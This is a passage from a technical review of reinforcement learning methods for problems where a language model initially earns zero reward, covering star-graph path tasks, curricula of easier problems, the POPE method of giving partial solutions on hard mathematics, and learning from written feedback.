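In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested several methods on a task where the starting model never succeeded. The prompt lists the edges of a star-shaped graph, in which several chains of nodes branch off a central node. The model must write the path from the centre to the end of one branch. A checker returns 1 if the entire path is correct and 0 otherwise.

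The hard version, Degree-10-Path-10, has ten branches and a correct path of ten nodes. The task requires no outside knowledge, and software can generate it at any difficulty. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it without error would succeed a tenth of the time. The starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, apparently could not reach even that rate.

Prakash and Buvanesh sampled five answers per prompt. They ruled out supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions to test what reinforcement learning could do without it. The table summarizes the four methods, none of which solved any test graph.

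| Method | What it adds | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | nothing beyond the checker's reward | all answers earned zero, so all advantages were zero |
| VinePPO | step values from the policy's own continuations | all continuations failed, so all step values were zero |
| Rewarding Progress | step values from a prover | the first prover never succeeded, and stronger ones gave a signal that the policy could not use |
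| Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning | an objective that asks for at least one correct answer among N | there was no success to reinforce, and penalties on failures made training unstable |

Prakash and Buvanesh tried to rule out simple mistakes in their setup. They gave VinePPO more continuations and trained both step-reward methods about five times as long as the other two. All four methods worked on graphs with three branches and paths of three nodes, where the starting model already succeeded about 20% of the time. VinePPO needed fewer training steps than Dr. GRPO there.

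Prakash and Buvanesh first tested Rewarding Progress with a prover that picked the best of four answers from the starting model. That model never succeeded, so the step rewards were zero. They then used two stronger provers, based on models that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. These gave non-zero step rewards about 50% and 60% of the time, but the policy often ended up repeating characters or words until it reached the length limit.

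They suggest that the provers were too unlike the policy, so steps that were useful to a prover did not help the policy. This explanation fits Setlur and colleagues' condition for a good prover, but no experiment isolated the cause. The implementation also estimated step values from fresh continuations, whereas the original method trained a model to predict them. The failure therefore doesn't rule out other outside step scorers.

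Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning, which aims to make the model's answers more diverse by rewarding it for getting at least one of N right, failed for a different reason. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried it on graphs with five branches and paths of five nodes, which Dr. GRPO can solve. With a weak penalty for straying from the starting model, the answers again turned into repeated characters. With a stronger penalty at the start, training was stable but the model learned nothing.

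They blame the large negative updates that occur when failure is nearly certain. With N = 8, their formula gives wrong answers a weight between 7 and 8 before clipping at every failure rate, so the weight hardly grows as failures become more common. But if every answer is wrong, no positive updates balance the negative ones.

### Adding easier graphs

Prakash and Buvanesh then left Dr. GRPO unchanged and made half of the training graphs easier, with five branches and paths of five nodes. The model learned to solve the hard graphs too. The prover that solved about 65% of the hard graphs had trained only on these easier ones, and training on the equal mixture raised that share to about 85%.

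A simple calculation suggests how this can happen. Suppose the model chooses a branch at random and then follows each remaining edge correctly with probability 0.5. On an easier graph, it has three edges left after choosing a branch and succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.5³, or 2.5%. On a hard graph, it has eight edges left and succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.5⁸, or 0.04%. If practice on the easier graphs raises its accuracy per edge to 0.95, it succeeds on hard graphs 6.6% of the time. About 29% of groups of five hard-graph answers would then contain a success.

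Two other sets of easier graphs did not help:

- With two branches and paths of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before giving an answer. That is enough on a graph with two branches but usually not on one with ten.
- With five branches and paths of two nodes, the destination is next to the centre. The model learned to look up a single edge and showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs.

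In both cases the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half. The first result is somewhat surprising, because training on graphs with two branches should also give the model practice in following chains. A model that correctly explored two of ten branches would succeed 20% of the time, so this model must have had some further difficulty with the larger graphs.

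It may be hard to know in advance which easier problems will help. When Prakash and Buvanesh trained a model on an equal mix of the three easier sets and the hard graphs, it learned to solve all of them. They therefore recommend including problems of every available difficulty. They attribute the transfer to the model learning skills, such as tracing a branch and then backtracking, so that it can search among these skills instead of individual tokens.

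These results cover one 1.5-billion-parameter model on one artificial task. They show that training on easier problems can make a hard one learnable without any change to the algorithm. But the puzzle's adjustable size makes it unusually well suited to this approach, since mathematics problems don't come in smaller versions that require exactly the same skills.

### Starting from part of a solution

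In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics problems and reached a much less favourable conclusion about easier examples. They selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts, each limited to 32,000 tokens. The model could still solve some of these problems, since new attempts succeeded 0.57% of the time on average. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts.

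They first tried several ways to make the model explore more:

- An entropy bonus with a penalty for straying from the starting model did not make more problems solvable, and the entropy soon grew out of control.
- A looser upper clipping limit was supposed to let rare correct answers have more influence. It also raised the entropy without solving noticeably more problems. Qu and colleagues explain that one update can weaken the model's usual choices without making it able to reproduce the rare correct answer.
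- Optimizing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct, solved fewer problems as k increased. When p is close to zero, the exact gradient of pass@k is about k times the gradient of p, so this objective points in almost the same direction for a single hard prompt.

POPE (privileged on-policy exploration) instead gives the model the beginning of a known solution. For each hard problem, Qu and colleagues try openings of several lengths and choose the shortest one from which the starting model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a randomly chosen opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. They instruct the model to continue from the opening, and train it with GRPO on equal numbers of problems with and without one. The opening is part of the prompt, so the model doesn't learn to imitate it.

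The table shows accuracy in percent. The hard set and the basic easy set each contain 256 problems, and the starting model solves the easy ones about 30% of the time. HMMT is another American mathematics competition, usually harder than the AIME.

| Training | Hard problems, 1 attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 7.42 | 48.13 | 29.06 |
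| Hard problems | 13.55 | 32.89 | 49.58 | 31.04 |
| Hard problems with POPE | 15.50 | 42.53 | 53.12 | 37.81 |
| Hard and 256 easy problems | 8.22 | 23.81 | 57.19 | 37.19 |
| Hard and 256 easy problems with POPE | 14.32 | 38.93 | 58.75 | 38.12 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.24 | 25.12 | 61.88 | 37.03 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems with POPE | 13.98 | 36.42 | 62.01 | 40.45 |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.00 | 12.37 | 33.89 | 24.50 |
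| Fine-tuning on openings and the model's own successful continuations | 5.14 | 24.50 | 38.12 | 30.08 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the hard problems raised the single-attempt success rate from 0.57% to 13.55%, so rewards were rare but not absent. With POPE, that rate was only two points higher, but the share of problems solved within 16 attempts was almost ten points higher. POPE seems to have helped mainly by enabling the model to solve more of the problems. Its benefit was much larger when the training data also included easy problems.

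Fine-tuning on the human solutions made the model worse on both competitions. A short supervised phase had helped on NarrativeQA, but here the model already had its own way of reasoning. Qu and colleagues suggest that imitating solutions in a very different style disrupted that reasoning.

### How can guided practice help without guidance?

Practice at finishing a solution from a given opening doesn't necessarily teach a model to write the opening itself. Qu and colleagues argue that this practice still helps on the unguided problem, because the model learns how to succeed from a promising point and then only has to reach a similar one. Reasoning models also often go back over earlier steps, so their guided answers cover material close to the start of the problem.

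To test this, Qu and colleagues told the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to the given opening. It then solved more of the guided problems but fewer of the unguided ones. This supports the idea that revisiting the opening helps the model learn to solve problems without it, although the changed instruction may have affected its answers in other ways.

The opening of a solution gives the model information that zero rewards don't, but this helps only if the model can build on it. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be enough for problems that require knowledge the model doesn't have. The method also needs a reference solution for every hard problem, not just a final answer.

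### Why did easier problems help in one study and hurt in the other?

Adding easier graphs to the training data made the hard graphs learnable, but adding easier mathematics problems reduced the gains on hard ones. Qu and colleagues attribute their mathematics result to ray interference, a tendency of reinforcement learning to keep improving on problems that already earn reward while progress on others stalls. Frequently solved problems also dominate the gradient of a mixed batch.

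In a small experiment with one easy and one hard problem, the easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one when the two were unrelated, but less so when they were closely related. The easier graphs with five-node paths were about as closely related to the hard graphs as possible, since they required the same kind of search on a smaller scale.

The starting points also differed. The model never solved the hard graphs, so adding easier ones couldn't interrupt progress. The hard mathematics problems already produced occasional successes, and adding 1,000 easy problems reduced them to a fifth of the training set. Less practice on the hard problems may therefore explain part of the lower accuracy. Qu and colleagues found that the share of hard problems solved within 32 attempts levelled off when they trained on the mixture but kept rising when they trained on hard problems alone, which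 suggests that interference contributed too.

The two studies are compatible if easier problems help mainly when they teach a skill that the hard ones require and the model lacks. Ordinary easy problems can still improve accuracy on other problems. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, adding them raised accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 49.58% to as much as 61.88%, even as accuracy on the hard training problems fell.

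### Learning from written feedback

A written critique can provide information without giving the model a solution to copy. Song and colleagues, whose bound on the signal-to-noise ratio appeared earlier, study a setting in which the model answers, receives written feedback and answers again. The feedback is available only during training, so the model has to learn to give a better first answer without it. They propose two ways to achieve this:

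- In self-distillation, the model learns to produce, from the original prompt alone, the kind of answer it gives after reading feedback.
- In feedback modelling, the model also learns to predict the feedback on its answers.

Self-distillation is useful if the critique makes success much more likely. Suppose a model solves a problem 0.1% of the time without a critique and 10% of the time after reading one. The chance of at least one correct answer in eight samples then rises from 0.8% to 57%. As with POPE, the model finds the successful answer itself, but with help it won't have later.

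Feedback modelling can produce a gradient even if every revised answer also fails. Two answers that both earn zero may receive different comments, such as "the second equation has the wrong sign" and "this method cannot work for negative numbers". The model learns to predict each word of the comment through ordinary supervised training. This helps only to the extent that predicting a criticism and avoiding the mistake share parameters.

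Song and colleagues report that both methods outperformed their comparison methods on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. These results support using richer feedback in general, but they don't isolate problems on which every first attempt fails. The feedback also has to be accurate and specific, since a critique that contains only "wrong answer" adds no information to the zero reward.
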